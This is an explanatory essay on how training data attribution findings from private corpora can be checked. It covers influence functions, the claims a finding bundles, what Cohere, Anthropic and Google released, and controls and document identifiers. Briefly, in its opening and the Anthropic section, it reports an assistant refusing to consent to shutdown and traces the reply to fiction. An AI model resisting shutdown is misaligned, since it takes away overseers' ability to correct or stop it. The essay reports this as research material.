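# Publishing evidence for training data attribution without releasing the training corpus

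## What an attribution finding claims and how it could be checked

Training data attribution estimates how much each document in a language model's training data contributed to a given output. A language model learns to predict text from a very large corpus, and its training produces billions of numbers, called parameters, in which nobody can point to the trace of a single document. Attribution works backwards from an output to the documents that made it more likely. Developers use the results to debug models and choose data, and rights holders could use them to argue for payment. When a model's output includes a plea not to be shut down, safety researchers want to know whether the plea is pieced together from science fiction or is something less familiar. Attribution differs from citing a source because it looks for the documents that shaped the parameters behind an answer, whether or not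 those documents support it.

Researchers at the language model developers Anthropic and Cohere have published attribution findings about models whose training corpora remain private. Nobody outside the companies can rerun the search, so readers have to work out which parts of a finding are supported by evidence and which they must take on the developer's word. Knowing how researchers arrive at a finding helps with this.

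### How a study runs

A study begins with queries, each made up of a prompt and a completion, the text that follows it, such as "What is the capital of Australia?" and "Canberra". The researchers then draw a candidate pool, the set of documents they will examine, which is usually a sample of the corpus. For each pair of document and query, they compute an influence score, which estimates how the likelihood of the completion would change if the document's weight in training changed. These scores form the score matrix, with one row per document and one column per query. For each query, the researchers rank the documents by score and read the ones at the top, and sometimes also the ones at the bottom, which made the completion less likely. They then look for a pattern in these retrieved documents and write a conclusion.

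In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) scored 5 million documents against 80 queries and searched the 500 highest-scoring documents for each query's answer. They concluded that the models had learned arithmetic from documents showing how to do it rather than from documents containing the answers.

### The influence function

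The direct way to find out what a document contributed is to train the model again without it and compare. That takes one training run per document, which is hopeless for a corpus of any size. Influence functions, a tool from the robust statistics of the 1970s that Koh and Liang brought to deep learning in 2017, estimate the outcome without retraining. The form that Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, scaled up to models of 52 billion parameters is

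I = −(query gradient) × (inverse Hessian) × (document gradient)

or, in symbols, I(d) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d, θ), where θ stands for the trained parameters and d for the document.

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. L(d, θ) is the loss on the document, which measures how badly the model predicts its text. The document gradient lists how fast that loss rises as each parameter increases. Training on the document moves the parameters in the opposite direction, which is why the formula has a minus sign. The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss over the corpus, and it measures how sharply that loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the document's effect in directions where the average loss rises steeply, because the rest of the corpus keeps the parameters from moving far in those directions. It allows a larger effect in directions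 where the average loss hardly changes. The query gradient lists how fast f, the log probability of the completion given the prompt, rises as each parameter increases. The whole product estimates how much training on the document makes that completion more likely.

Suppose a model has a single parameter, the query gradient is 3, the document gradient is −2 and the Hessian is 4. The score is −(3 × ¼ × −2) = 1.5, so giving the document more weight makes the completion more likely. With a Hessian of 40, the same gradients give a score of 0.15.

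An attribution finding is a claim about how the model's output would change if one more copy of the document were added to the training set. In Grosse and colleagues' work, a score of 1 means that the extra copy raises the log-probability of the whole completion by 1, which multiplies its probability by about 2.7. Because the formula is a linear approximation, removing the document has the same estimated effect with the opposite sign.

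For neural networks this reading is too generous, because the derivation assumes that training reached a unique best setting of the parameters. Real networks have many equally good settings, and developers stop training before reaching any of them. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022), Juhan Bae and colleagues showed that the scores are often a poor match for actual retraining. The scores are a much better match for the proximal Bregman response function, which describes how the finished model changes when one document is given slightly more weight and the parameters adjust, with a penalty for drifting from the finished model's outputs and parameters. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, accordingly treat a score as the trained model's response to extra weight on a sentence, rather than as a forecast of what retraining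 without the sentence would do. A headline that uses the word "drove" claims more than this.

Nobody computes the formula exactly at scale. The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter, so for a 52-billion-parameter model it has about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, far too many to store or invert. Researchers instead compute a structured approximation and store it as the curvature data. Grosse and colleagues adapted a method called EK-FAC, which treats the layers of the network as independent of one another and summarises each with a few much smaller matrices.

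Document gradients also take a lot of compute. Each requires a forward and backward pass through the model, so computing them for a whole corpus takes about as much compute as pretraining did. Researchers can reuse each gradient for as many queries as fit in memory (about 80 for Ruis and colleagues), but scoring the whole corpus still requires one full pass. Grosse and colleagues tried narrowing the pool beforehand to the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with each query. They concluded that this biased the results significantly, because it hides documents that bear on a query without sharing its vocabulary. Researchers therefore have to sample the corpus, except at small scale. Dai and colleagues, whose models have about 67 million parameters, could score every one of the roughly 2.4 million sentences in their corpus.

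### Seven assertions

A finding such as "these documents drove this answer" sounds like one claim. It bundles at least seven:

1. Text: the document says what the developer quotes.
2. Membership: the model trained on the document.
3. Pool: the documents searched fairly represent the corpus.
4. Score: the developer computed the number in the way described.
5. Ranking: no higher-scoring document is missing from the list.
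6. Queries: the developer did not pick them after seeing results.
7. Meaning: the documents shaped the output in the way claimed.

An invented study shows how they can differ. A developer has a private corpus of a thousand documents and draws ten as its pool. It asks its model "What is the capital of Australia?" (the model answers "Canberra") and "What is 15% of 80?" (the model answers "12"), and gets these scores.

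| Document | Capital query | Percentage query |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Encyclopedia entry stating that Canberra is the capital | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| 2. Quiz sheet on world capitals | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| 3. Report on a parliamentary sitting in Canberra | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| 4. Travel blog that calls Sydney the capital | −0.04 | 0.00 |
| 5. School worksheet working through percentages | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| 6. Code for a tip calculator | 0.00 | 0.05 |
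| 7. Tax leaflet with the line "15% of 80 is 12" | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| 8. Bread recipe | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 9. Football report | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 10. Poem | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The developer publishes documents 1, 2, 5 and 6 with their scores, and concludes that the model recalls the capital from documents that state it and calculates the percentage from documents that show the method. Any one of the seven assertions can be false while the other six are true.

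The claim about the text is false if the worksheet in the corpus calculates 20% of 60 and the developer changes this to 15% of 60 when editing it for publication. The worksheet still shows the method, and the original received a score of 0.06, but the published version looks closer to the query than the original.

The membership claim is false if a duplicate filter removed the quiz sheet before training and the developer drew its candidate pool from the unfiltered files. The formula would still return 0.07, because it estimates the effect of adding a document, so it can score any text, including text the model was not trained on. A high score is therefore no evidence of membership.

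Suppose next that the developer drew its ten documents only from reference works, worksheets and other edited material, while half the corpus consists of forum posts, and that one forum thread about this very sum would have scored 0.40. The worksheet and the tip calculator would still have had the influence the developer claims, but they would be only a small part of what influenced the answer, because the pool excluded forum posts. Ruis and colleagues concede that their own random sample could have a similar problem. If reasoning depends on documents so rare that the sample missed them, the opposite of their conclusion follows. They think this is unlikely, partly because the documents they did find are plainly relevant.

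Scores can be wrong even when the documents are ranked correctly. If a bug multiplies every score by ten, the ranking stays the same, but the encyclopedia entry's score becomes 0.9 instead of 0.09. One more copy of the entry would then seem to multiply the probability of "Canberra" by about 2.5, when the true factor is about 1.09.

The ranking is wrong if the tax leaflet actually scored 0.08 and the developer left it out, perhaps because the publisher objected or because a document containing the answer would undermine the conclusion. Unlike the forum thread, which nobody scored, the leaflet was in the pool and the developer had its score.

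Suppose every number in the table is correct, but the developer tried twenty percentage questions and published only one. For the other nineteen, the top-ranked document contained the bare answer. Checking the published rows would not reveal this.

Finally, a finding can be wrong about what the score means. The encyclopedia entry repeats the word "Canberra" forty times, and its score of 0.09 comes from that repetition. The entry would score the same without the sentence about the capital. The claim that the model recalls the fact from a statement of it is therefore wrong, even though the quotation is accurate, the model trained on the entry, and the score and rank are correct.

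This last failure has been the easiest to find in real experiments, at least where the corpus is open. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained one model on public text and another on the same text without the sentences that carried a given fact or grammatical construction. They kept only the queries that the first model alone got right, since there is good reason to think the removed sentences taught it those answers. They then checked how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences came from the removed set. For one construction (sentences like "There are few cars") the share reached 86%. For reflexives such as "himself" it was at most 30%, and for facts no method got above 35%. On Wikipedia, two thirds of the top ten sentences for a fact mentioned only one of its two entities, such as Paris without France, and only 19% mentioned both. Some were little more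 than a place name and a date. The models were small and each was trained only once, so the percentages may not carry over to larger ones. Sindlinger and colleagues regard many of the other sentences as indirectly relevant, and a sentence that merely mentions Paris may well have helped. But a high score is naturally taken to mean that the document taught the fact by stating it, and these results cast doubt on that reading.

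Dai and colleagues tested their influence scores by deleting data and retraining. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they set aside the sentences that display it, deleted the 60,000 most influential of the rest, and trained again from the same starting point. For every phenomenon in all five of their models, accuracy fell further than after deleting 60,000 random sentences of matching length and word frequency, with a median gap of about 12 percentage points. This is good evidence that the scores identified sentences that matter as a group. It is weak evidence about any one sentence, and a published finding usually shows a handful.

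### Which evidence goes with which claim

Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) make a similar list in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, but their aim is to get developers to use attribution when choosing what to train on next. They separate five questions that people tend to treat as one. The last column compares these questions with the seven assertions.

| Question | Evidence it needs | What stays open | Among the seven |
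|---|---|---|---|
| Which data contributed? | Scores for a stated target and a stated counterfactual | Whether the same data will help in later training | Score and ranking, with text, membership and pool taken for granted |
| What might explain the contribution? | Reading the documents and weighing rival explanations | Whether the model really depends on the pattern a reader sees | Meaning, as a hypothesis |
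| Does the relationship predict new cases? | Predictions tested on evidence not used to make them | Whether changing the data would have the predicted effect | Queries, and part of meaning |
| Does changing the data help? | A comparison that isolates the change and tracks side effects | Whether the explanation behind the change was right | Meaning, as cause and effect |
| How does the data shape the computation? | A separately validated account linking data, internal representations and behaviour | Which data to choose in future | Outside the seven, unless the finding claims a mechanism |

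The two lists overlap only partly. Matlin and colleagues barely mention three of the seven assertions (text, membership and pool). They write for people who hold the corpus, and the comparison they propose uses open data, so nobody in their setting needs to ask whether a quotation is accurate or whether a document was in the training set. However, they draw much finer distinctions about meaning. For instance, they point out that removing a document, reweighting it and replacing a mixture of documents are separate counterfactuals, and that an estimate for one does not support conclusions about another.

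Coalson and colleagues used influence scores in 2025 to find the documents behind toxic output in a model of 160 million parameters. Removing the top-ranked tenth of the documents cut toxicity by no more than 10%. Removing half cut it by a third but noticeably reduced the model's general ability. They got much larger reductions only after moving from whole documents to individual tokens, the word-sized pieces that a model reads, because the document scores had mixed toxic passages with shared function words and stray outliers. A developer could have published that first ranking and passed every check on text, membership, pool, score and ranking, but the statement "these documents drove the toxicity" would still have implied a much larger effect than deleting them had.

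Releasing the whole corpus, along with the weights and the code, would settle most of these questions. An outsider could confirm that the quoted text and its source document are in the corpus, draw a new pool, recompute the scores and look for anything missing from the list. Searching the whole corpus would still take about as much compute as pretraining, and Sindlinger and colleagues scored only a sample of 5 million sentences even though they had open corpora and their own models. The outsider would also have to trust that the released files are the ones the model trained on. They still wouldn't know when the developer chose its queries, but this would matter less because anyone could run new ones. The hardest question to settle would be whether the high-scoring sentences had the effect they appeared to have. Sindlinger and colleagues and Dai and colleagues had every document their models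 had trained on, and both teams still had to train new models to find out.

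## What laboratories have released with their attribution studies

Neither Cohere nor Anthropic published the corpus behind its attribution study, or even the sample it searched. Cohere's researchers released all of their questions and a selection of documents, while Anthropic's printed long passages of training text in their paper.

### Cohere

Ruis and colleagues studied two models from Cohere's Command R series, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, which Cohere had trained on the same data. They used five million documents of 512 tokens each, about 2.5 billion tokens in total, because longer documents tend to cover several topics and are hard to interpret. To make the pool resemble the corpus, they took several examples from each batch that the models saw during pretraining. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones. Both models calculated the slopes of lines,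 while only the smaller one did two-step arithmetic and only the larger one solved linear equations. Another 20 control questions per model resembled the others but required no recall or reasoning. Scoring the documents against 100 queries for each model produced a billion scores.

Ruis and colleagues used two versions of a model to compute each score. They computed the document gradients and curvature data with the pretrained base model, but took the answers and query gradients from a version that Cohere had trained further to follow instructions. Their statistics use the plain scores, but before reading any documents they divided each score by the size of the document's gradient and ranked again, which filters out some noise. An outsider who obtained and sorted the plain scores could therefore get a different top ten from the one the team read.

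"Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models" acknowledges in its reproducibility statement that the models and data are proprietary, and lists what the team offers instead. The most complete item is the query set, which includes every question, every completion and the keywords used to search for answers. For a question about the tallest mountain in the world, the keywords include "Mount Everest", "29029" and "8848". Readers can judge whether these questions suit the conclusion, but they can't tell whether the team tried others and dropped them.

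The statement also covers training documents that contain answers and documents that show how to calculate a slope. In a companion post, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) say they share "some" of the answer documents and some of the 20 slope documents they found (7 with code, 13 with equations). They also link to an online demo with some of the top and bottom documents for each query. This is decent evidence for the positive half of their finding, since a reader can see that a high-ranking document shows how to calculate a slope.

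The other half is that the answers to the mathematical questions hardly ever appear among the 500 highest-ranking documents. A selection of those documents can't establish this. To check it, a reader would need all 500 documents for each of the 40 mathematical queries on both models, or 40,000 query-document pairs.

The released documents are not always verbatim. Ruis and colleagues note under their main figure that all its documents and queries are redacted versions of real data, and in the post they explain that they removed a username and a date from one document for privacy. They say this document came from RefinedWeb, a web corpus that the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi has partly published, so a reader could look for the original. Finding it would confirm the quotation but not that Cohere trained on the document, since anyone can quote from a public dataset.

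Cohere has also published weights for the 35-billion-parameter model, but they come from the final stage of training, after the version that answered the questions, so they match neither of the two versions used to produce the scores. The statement lists no weights for the smaller model. The remaining items are the team's settings, the prompts with which a larger Cohere model searched the top 500 documents for answers, and the result of a check in which the team's internal code agreed almost perfectly with a public implementation. The supplement also contains the correlations between all pairs of queries, which summarise the 5 million scores for each query but do not include them.

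The statement does not list the document pool, the document identifiers, the scores, or the curvature data, which contained more than 300 billion numbers.

### Anthropic

Grosse and colleagues include most of their evidence in the paper itself. In their opening example, a user asks an AI assistant to consent to being shut down, and the assistant refuses. The first figure shows cropped versions of the sequences (their word for documents) that most influenced this reply in a 52-billion-parameter model and an 810-million-parameter model. An appendix contains the complete top ten for each model. Other appendices contain the queries and crowdworkers' summaries of influential sequences.

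At least one of these texts is easy to check. The top sequence for the larger model is a scene from Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2010: Odyssey Two*, in which a computer named Hal talks with Chandra and Curnow during a countdown. Anyone with the book can compare the two, though again a match would not prove that the novel was in Anthropic's corpus.

Grosse and colleagues also shaded the text to mark which words raised or lowered the score, which helps readers spot weak matches in meaning. For example, one of the top sequences for the smaller model describes how clergy in Connecticut elected a bishop after the American Revolution. It has nothing to do with shutting down an AI, but both it and the assistant's reply contain the word "existing".

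Some of the researchers' claims go beyond the lists they printed. They write that all of the top 20 sequences for the smaller model share short strings of words with the query but have little or no connection to it in meaning, yet they print only ten. They also discuss three sequences for the larger model together, as if they came from one ranking: the scene with Hal, a man dying of thirst in the desert, and an account of chronic illness in which parts of the body argue with each other. According to the figure's headings, the one about illness came from a separate pool that the researchers had first filtered by shared vocabulary, a step they found to bias the results.

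Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that they searched only a fraction of the corpus and probably missed sequences with more influence than those they show. They also note that a fine-tuned assistant wrote the reply, while the scores are for the pretrained model. In their introduction they refer readers to the appendices for more text and mention no code, scores or weights to download.

Claims about the size of the scores are especially hard to check, because a reader can't test them by reading ten sequences, even in full. In its own summary of the research, for example, Anthropic reports that any one sequence has much less influence than the information content of a typical sentence, and concludes that the model does not appear to recite individual training examples.

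### Studies on open corpora

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues at Google (2024) trained a model of 8 billion parameters on the English part of C4, a public web corpus. They scored all 365 million of its passages, about 160 billion tokens, against some 5,400 factual prompts such as "Carleton College is located in the following country". To avoid sampling, they compressed each passage's gradient to 65,536 numbers and stored the results, which take up 87 terabytes. Processing the whole corpus still takes a lot of computation, but it only has to be done once because later queries can use the stored gradients.

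The attribution scores measure how closely two compressed gradients align, so a score does not translate directly into a change in probability. To test the scores, the researchers trained the finished model for one more step on a single retrieved passage and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. The average gain was 2.11% for the ten highest-scoring passages, against 0.83% for passages from BM25, a standard keyword search.

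Keyword search was better at finding passages that state the fact. It put one in the top ten for 84.5% of the prompts, compared with 51.5% for the influence method. Both figures rely on an automatic judge that was wrong in roughly one in eight of the cases the team checked by hand, but the gap is much too wide for those errors to explain.

Chang and colleagues released the prompts, the model's outputs and an online viewer for the retrieved passages, which also covers arithmetic, commonsense reasoning and open-ended writing. In the paper they print the top passage for a random sample of prompts, which shows typical quality better than chosen examples would. Some of the passages are poor. For example, one prompt asks where a Jean-Baptiste Forest was born, and the top passage for the dataset's reference answer, Paris, is about a different Jean-Baptiste.

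Google's list of releases does not include the weights or the 87-terabyte store. Outsiders checking Google's study are thus in nearly the opposite position to those checking Cohere's. They can look up every quoted passage in C4 and search the corpus for passages that the method overlooked, but they can't recompute the scores without the model. They could train a similar model on C4, but this would be expensive and its scores would probably differ. They also have to take Google's word that the model trained only on C4.

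The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, publishes the training corpora of its OLMo models along with the weights and code. In 2025 it added OLMoTrace, a tool that finds the longer passages of a model's answer that appear word for word in the training data and shows the documents containing them. For these models, a reader can check within seconds what a document says and whether it was in the training data, provided that the files Ai2 released are the ones it trained on.

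OLMoTrace searches for exact text matches and does not estimate influence. If the model in the invented study had written "15% of 80 is 12", the search would find the tax leaflet, which contains that sentence and scored 0.02. It would miss the school worksheet, which scored 0.06, because the worksheet shows how to work out a percentage without using those words.

### The inventory

The table sets what each of the three influence studies made available against the seven assertions.

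| Assertion | Ruis and colleagues (Cohere) | Grosse and colleagues (Anthropic) | Chang and colleagues (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Some documents, with redactions | Full top ten for some queries, cropped text in the first figure | Retrieved passages in a viewer, and a public corpus to compare them with |
| Membership | Cohere's word | Anthropic's word | C4 is public, but its use in training is Google's word |
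| Pool | A description of the sampling, without the sample | An acknowledgement that the search covered a fraction of the corpus | The whole corpus |
| Score | Agreement with public code, and weights from a later stage of the 35-billion-parameter model | No code, scores or weights mentioned | A one-step training test, without weights or stored gradients |
| Ranking | Some top and bottom documents | Top ten for some queries | Top passages for each query in the viewer |
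| Queries | All questions, completions and keywords | Queries in an appendix | Prompts and model outputs |
| Meaning | Some answer and slope documents, and the prompts for classifying documents | Shading by word, and crowdworkers' summaries | A public corpus in which to look for rival explanations |

All three teams shared their queries freely, since queries take up little space and reveal little about the corpus. None lists a full score matrix among its releases. For the two private corpora, the evidence is weakest in the membership and pool rows, where readers have only the developer's description.

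### How much developers document about their corpora

Better documentation of the corpus would help readers assess the pool even if the documents stayed private. A reader who knew that half of a corpus was forum posts could ask whether half of the pool was too. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked whether developers publish this kind of information. They compared the official documentation for 41 entries (single releases or groups of variants) from 17 model families with 24 pretraining criteria from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford-led scorecard.

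The sample is selective and contains no Cohere or Anthropic models. Every model in it has downloadable weights, so it covers only developers who had already chosen to release something. ChatGPT did the first round of scoring. Both authors then checked every decision, but the second worked from the first's records.

On average, the entries met 8.9 of the 24 criteria. The 14 with open data and training code averaged about 16, while the 27 that offered little beyond the weights averaged about 5. Developers gave the size of the corpus in 37 of the 41 entries but broke the corpus down by domain, such as news, code or social media, in only three, all from the open group. A reader of an attribution study from a developer that keeps its corpus private is therefore unlikely to find a domain breakdown to compare with the pool.

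Later releases were often less informative than earlier ones. Across 24 comparisons between successive releases, Islam and Zaman counted 38 cases in which the later model no longer met a criterion and 28 in which it newly met one. Meta's report on the first Llama model listed seven sources of training data with the share from each, including 67% from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Meta's later reports contain no equivalent list.

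None of the 41 entries met the criterion for train-test overlap, which requires a developer to report how much of the material in every capability test it publishes also appears in the training data. The criterion is strict, and Llama 3.1 scored zero even though Meta had measured the overlap for several major benchmarks. The missing figures still matter for attribution, since Ruis and colleagues set out to learn whether models answer from solutions in their training data.

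No entry met the criterion for external data access either, which requires the developer to name at least one financially independent party with direct access to the training data. A zero again means that the documents do not name anyone, and the 14 open entries scored zero even though outsiders can obtain much of their data. The criterion matters more for a private corpus, because an independent party with access could confirm, without the developer publishing the corpus, that a quoted document is genuine and was in the training set.

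## The text and identifiers of retrieved documents

The most direct evidence a developer can publish is the text of the retrieved documents, with identifiers that show where each one came from. Readers can use the text to judge whether a document is relevant to the query, and the identifier to look for the same text in a place the developer doesn't control.

### What readers can do with the text

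Readers who have the full text can repeat most of the work that researchers do after ranking the documents. Ruis and colleagues, for example, looked for the answers to their questions by searching the top 100 documents for keywords and having Command R+, a more capable Cohere model, search the top 500. They read the hits from both searches. Many of the keyword hits were false because a stray "7" was enough to count. They found the answer to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. For the mathematical questions, they found it twice for the smaller model and never for the larger one.

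These counts depend on judgement. Ruis and colleagues counted one document containing 7 − 4 = 3 and another containing 3 × 7 = 21 as together giving an answer. Both of the mathematical hits were split across documents in this way, so a rule requiring all the steps in one document would leave no mathematical hits. An outsider with all 500 documents for each question could apply a different rule and check whether the conclusion still holds.

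If the model's weights are public, readers can also recompute the scores of the published documents. They need the exact text the developer scored, because every token contributes to the document gradient. Ruis and colleagues scored 512-token pieces, and anyone who ran the formula on a two-line excerpt would be scoring a different document.

Excerpts are therefore the weakest form of release, because the developer chooses which lines to show and would naturally pick those that match the query. In the invented study, an excerpt from the encyclopedia entry could show the sentence that names the capital and leave out the forty repetitions of "Canberra" that produced the entry's score.

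Redacted text preserves more of the document than an excerpt does, so readers can usually see what sort of document it is and how long it is. But the missing names and numbers may be the evidence. If the developer blanks out the figures in the school worksheet, nobody can check whether it contains the sum from the query. Redaction does the least damage when the developer marks every change and leaves the rest verbatim. Developers use excerpts and redaction because of copyright and personal data, often with good reason.

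Publishing the full text of the listed documents avoids both problems for those documents only. Readers still can't see how they differ from the millions of documents that the developer scored but didn't list.

### Control samples

Suppose the bread recipe in the invented study gives each ingredient as a percentage of the flour's weight and works out the grams. The developer says the model draws on documents that show the method when it calculates percentages, and cites the worksheet and the tip calculator as evidence. But the recipe also shows the method, and it scored only 0.01. A reader who saw the recipe would wonder what else the worksheet and the tip calculator have in common. Perhaps both present the calculation as a question and an answer.

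To let readers make this comparison, a developer can publish a control sample of low-ranked documents, drawn at random from the pool, alongside the top-ranked ones. The developer shuffles the two groups together and hides the scores, and readers label every document before they learn which group it came from. If eight of the ten top-ranked documents show the method and none of 30 random ones do, the label separates the two groups. Documents that show the method then probably make up less than a tenth of the pool, because if they made up a tenth, a random sample of 30 would miss them all only about 4% of the time.

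The controls have to come from the whole pool, not the bottom of the ranking, because documents at the bottom are often about the same subject as the query, like the travel blog that calls Sydney the capital. Ruis and colleagues found that StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, supplied ten times as many of the top documents for mathematical questions as its share of the training data would predict, and they found similar patterns at the bottom. Comparing only the top with the bottom would have hidden the importance of code and technical discussion, which they found by comparing both ends with the training data as a whole.

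As a rough control, Ruis and colleagues also searched a random subset of the pool to check whether answers to the mathematical questions were missing from the top 500 documents only because they were missing from the pool. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, they found individual steps of the answer in documents ranked outside the top 500, and for one question they found the full answer. For slopes and linear equations, they found only three steps altogether. So there is fairly good evidence that the smaller model had arithmetic answers available and did not rely on them much, but the evidence for the other two tasks is thin. An appendix shows some of these lower-ranked documents with their ranks.

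A developer could still manipulate a control sample by filling it with unrelated documents, such as poems and football reports, so that any top ten retrieved documents would look relevant by comparison. Unless outsiders chose which documents to draw, readers would have to trust that the draw was random.

### How often high-scoring documents contain the evidence

People can judge only whether a document looks relevant, however carefully they read. To test that judgement, someone has to know independently which documents taught the model the answer. Sindlinger and colleagues came close to this by training models with and without the sentences that carry a given property, so they could check the top-scoring sentences against those they had removed.

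They trained models of 125 million and 356 million parameters on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens from Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain and permissively licensed text. For each of four grammatical constructions, they tested whether the model gave a correct sentence a higher probability than an incorrect one, such as "The boy hurt himself" against "The boy hurt herself". At 5.6 billion tokens, removing the sentences with reflexives lowered accuracy from 75% to 50%, no better than guessing. Removing the sentences like "There are few cars" lowered it only from 98% to 91%, perhaps because the filter missed some of them.

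Sindlinger and colleagues then compared three scoring methods that treat curvature differently. GradSim ignores curvature and measures how closely the directions of the document and query gradients match. TrackStar, which Chang and colleagues used on C4, estimates curvature from the gradients of the training data and the queries. K-FAC is closely related to EK-FAC, which Anthropic and Cohere used. The table shows the average share of the ten highest-scoring sentences that contained the construction in question, for the models trained on 5.6 billion tokens.

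| Construction | Queries | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantifier ("There are few cars") | 69 | 77% | 78% | 86% |
| Words that need a negative or similar context ("I'm not playing anymore") | 33 | 35% | 45% | 51% |
| Questions such as "Which girls ran?" | 191 | 37% | 15% | 50% |
| Reflexives ("The boy hurt himself") | 354 | 12% | 20% | 30% |

TrackStar did best on facts, such as which country Warsaw is the capital of. Of the documents it retrieved, 35% mentioned both halves of the fact for the model trained on Common Corpus, and 26% did for a model trained on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia.

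Even 35% is far above chance. For the Common Corpus model, the filter removed about 890,000 sentences to cover 113 facts, or very roughly 8,000 per fact, while the pool contained 5 million sentences, so ten drawn at random would almost never include one about the right fact. Without that comparison, a reader who found three or four relevant sentences in a top ten might dismiss the results as noise.

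In other ways, the percentages in the table overstate how well the methods work. Sindlinger and colleagues ranked each sentence by its score for the correct version of the query minus its score for the incorrect one, which cancels out influence on whatever the two versions share. Ruis and colleagues and Grosse and colleagues ranked documents by their influence on a single completion, since an ordinary answer has no ready-made incorrect version to compare it with. When Sindlinger and colleagues did the same, the results for facts, questions and "there" sentences barely changed, but those for reflexives and for words like "anymore" were substantially worse.

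The labels are also imperfect. The filter for questions relied on an automatic grammatical parser. When the team checked it by hand, only 62% of the sentences the filter selected contained the construction, and it found only 62% of the sentences that did. Some of the hits in the table are therefore false, and some of the misses are sentences that the filter should have removed.

The team kept 52 facts that only the full Common Corpus model knew, but the filtered model knew 30 that the full model got wrong. On Wikipedia the figures were 261 and 158. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the filtered model's gains to the removal of rival answers. For instance, a model that has rarely seen "Warsaw" is less likely to name it as the capital of the Czech Republic. But the two models also saw their training data in different orders, so some of the gains and losses may be due to chance. If so, some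 of the 52 facts never depended on the removed sentences and no scoring method could have traced them there, so the 35% may understate how well the methods work.

The sentences without the target property are the hardest to interpret. For the grammatical constructions, most of these sentences were still related to the construction in some way. "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn that "himself" goes with "the boy", and an ordinary negation could help it learn where "anymore" belongs. For facts, between 4% and 9% of the top sentences stated the same relation about a different subject, such as the capital of Germany when the query was about France.

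Sindlinger and colleagues worked out these categories by examining the sentences the method retrieved. Readers of a published top ten would do the same, but they can nearly always find some connection. "His" is so common that finding it in a high-scoring sentence means little unless it is rarer in a random sample.

On Wikipedia, 22% of the top sentences retrieved for facts had no finite verb, like "Buenos Aires, October 23." The team thinks its scoring favored these fragments because it scaled every gradient to the same length, which gives a single mention more weight in a very short text. Ruis and colleagues also corrected for gradient size before reading their documents, but those were all 512 tokens long, so such fragments should have been less of a problem.

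If most documents in a published top ten list show how to calculate a slope, and few documents in a control sample do, readers have good reason to believe that the model learned from documents of that kind. They have much less reason to believe that any particular document supplied the answer, even if it states the answer explicitly. They also can't dismiss a document because it doesn't state the answer, since the models in these experiments apparently learned a good deal from loosely related sentences.

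### What the text leaves on trust

A developer could easily fake an attribution finding by publishing the results of a keyword search, which might look more convincing than a real influence ranking. Sindlinger and colleagues also tested BM25, the keyword search that Chang and colleagues used as a comparison. For reflexives, all of BM25's top ten sentences contained the construction, compared with 30% for the best influence method. Relevant text is therefore no evidence that the developer calculated influence scores, or that it published every document that belonged at the top. A list that includes irrelevant-looking documents, like Anthropic's with its Connecticut clergy, is perhaps slightly more credible, although a forger could add such documents too.

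Readers also can't tell from the text how the developer sampled the documents it searched. Ruis and colleagues found that the influence of the top documents varied much more between factual questions than between mathematical ones. They infer that chance plays a larger role for factual questions in whether a random sample includes the most influential documents. Two honest teams could therefore draw different samples from the same corpus and publish quite different top-ten lists for the same factual question.

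Readers must also trust the developer that a retrieved document was in the training corpus, because the developer could print any text. *Data Portraits* (Marone and Van Durme, 2023) proposed releasing a compact record of hashes that lets outsiders test whether a passage was probably in a corpus without the developer redistributing the corpus.

### What an identifier leads to

An identifier replaces some of this trust in the developer with trust in whoever keeps the original, and how much depends on the kind of identifier.

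| Identifier | What a reader can recover | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| URL | Whatever the page shows today | The page may have changed or disappeared |
| URL and crawl date | An archived copy, if an archive saved the page around that date | The archive may have a different version or none |
| Common Crawl record (file, offset and digest) | The page exactly as the crawler received it | The reader still has to turn the page into the text that the model saw |
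| Dataset name and row | The text as the dataset's publisher processed it | Rows can move in a later release, so the version matters |
| Code repository, commit and file path | The file as it stood at that commit | The owner can delete the repository or make it private |

The Common Crawl record is the most precise of these for web pages. Common Crawl stores the pages it collects in large compressed files. For each page, its public index lists the name of the file that holds it, its position in that file (the offset), its length and a fingerprint called a digest. Suppose the developer in the invented study publishes these details for the school worksheet, with an offset of 731,204,518 and a length of 9,412 bytes. A reader can then take these steps.

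1. Request 9,412 bytes of the named file from Common Crawl, starting at byte 731,204,518. The rest of the file, which is typically about a gigabyte, isn't needed.
2. Decompress these bytes to get a single record, which contains the page's address, the time of the crawl and the page's HTML code.
3. Calculate the fingerprint of the HTML and compare it with the digest. If they match, the reader has the right page and it is intact.
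4. Remove the menus, scripts and formatting to get plain text, using the same program and settings as the developer.
5. Repeat any cleaning the developer did, cut the text into pieces of the same length and pick out the piece that the developer scored.
6. Compare that piece with the published document.

If the texts match, the reader knows that the page contained the worksheet on the date of the crawl, but not whether the developer trained on it. If the crawl took place after training ended, the record isn't evidence that the text was available in time to be used.

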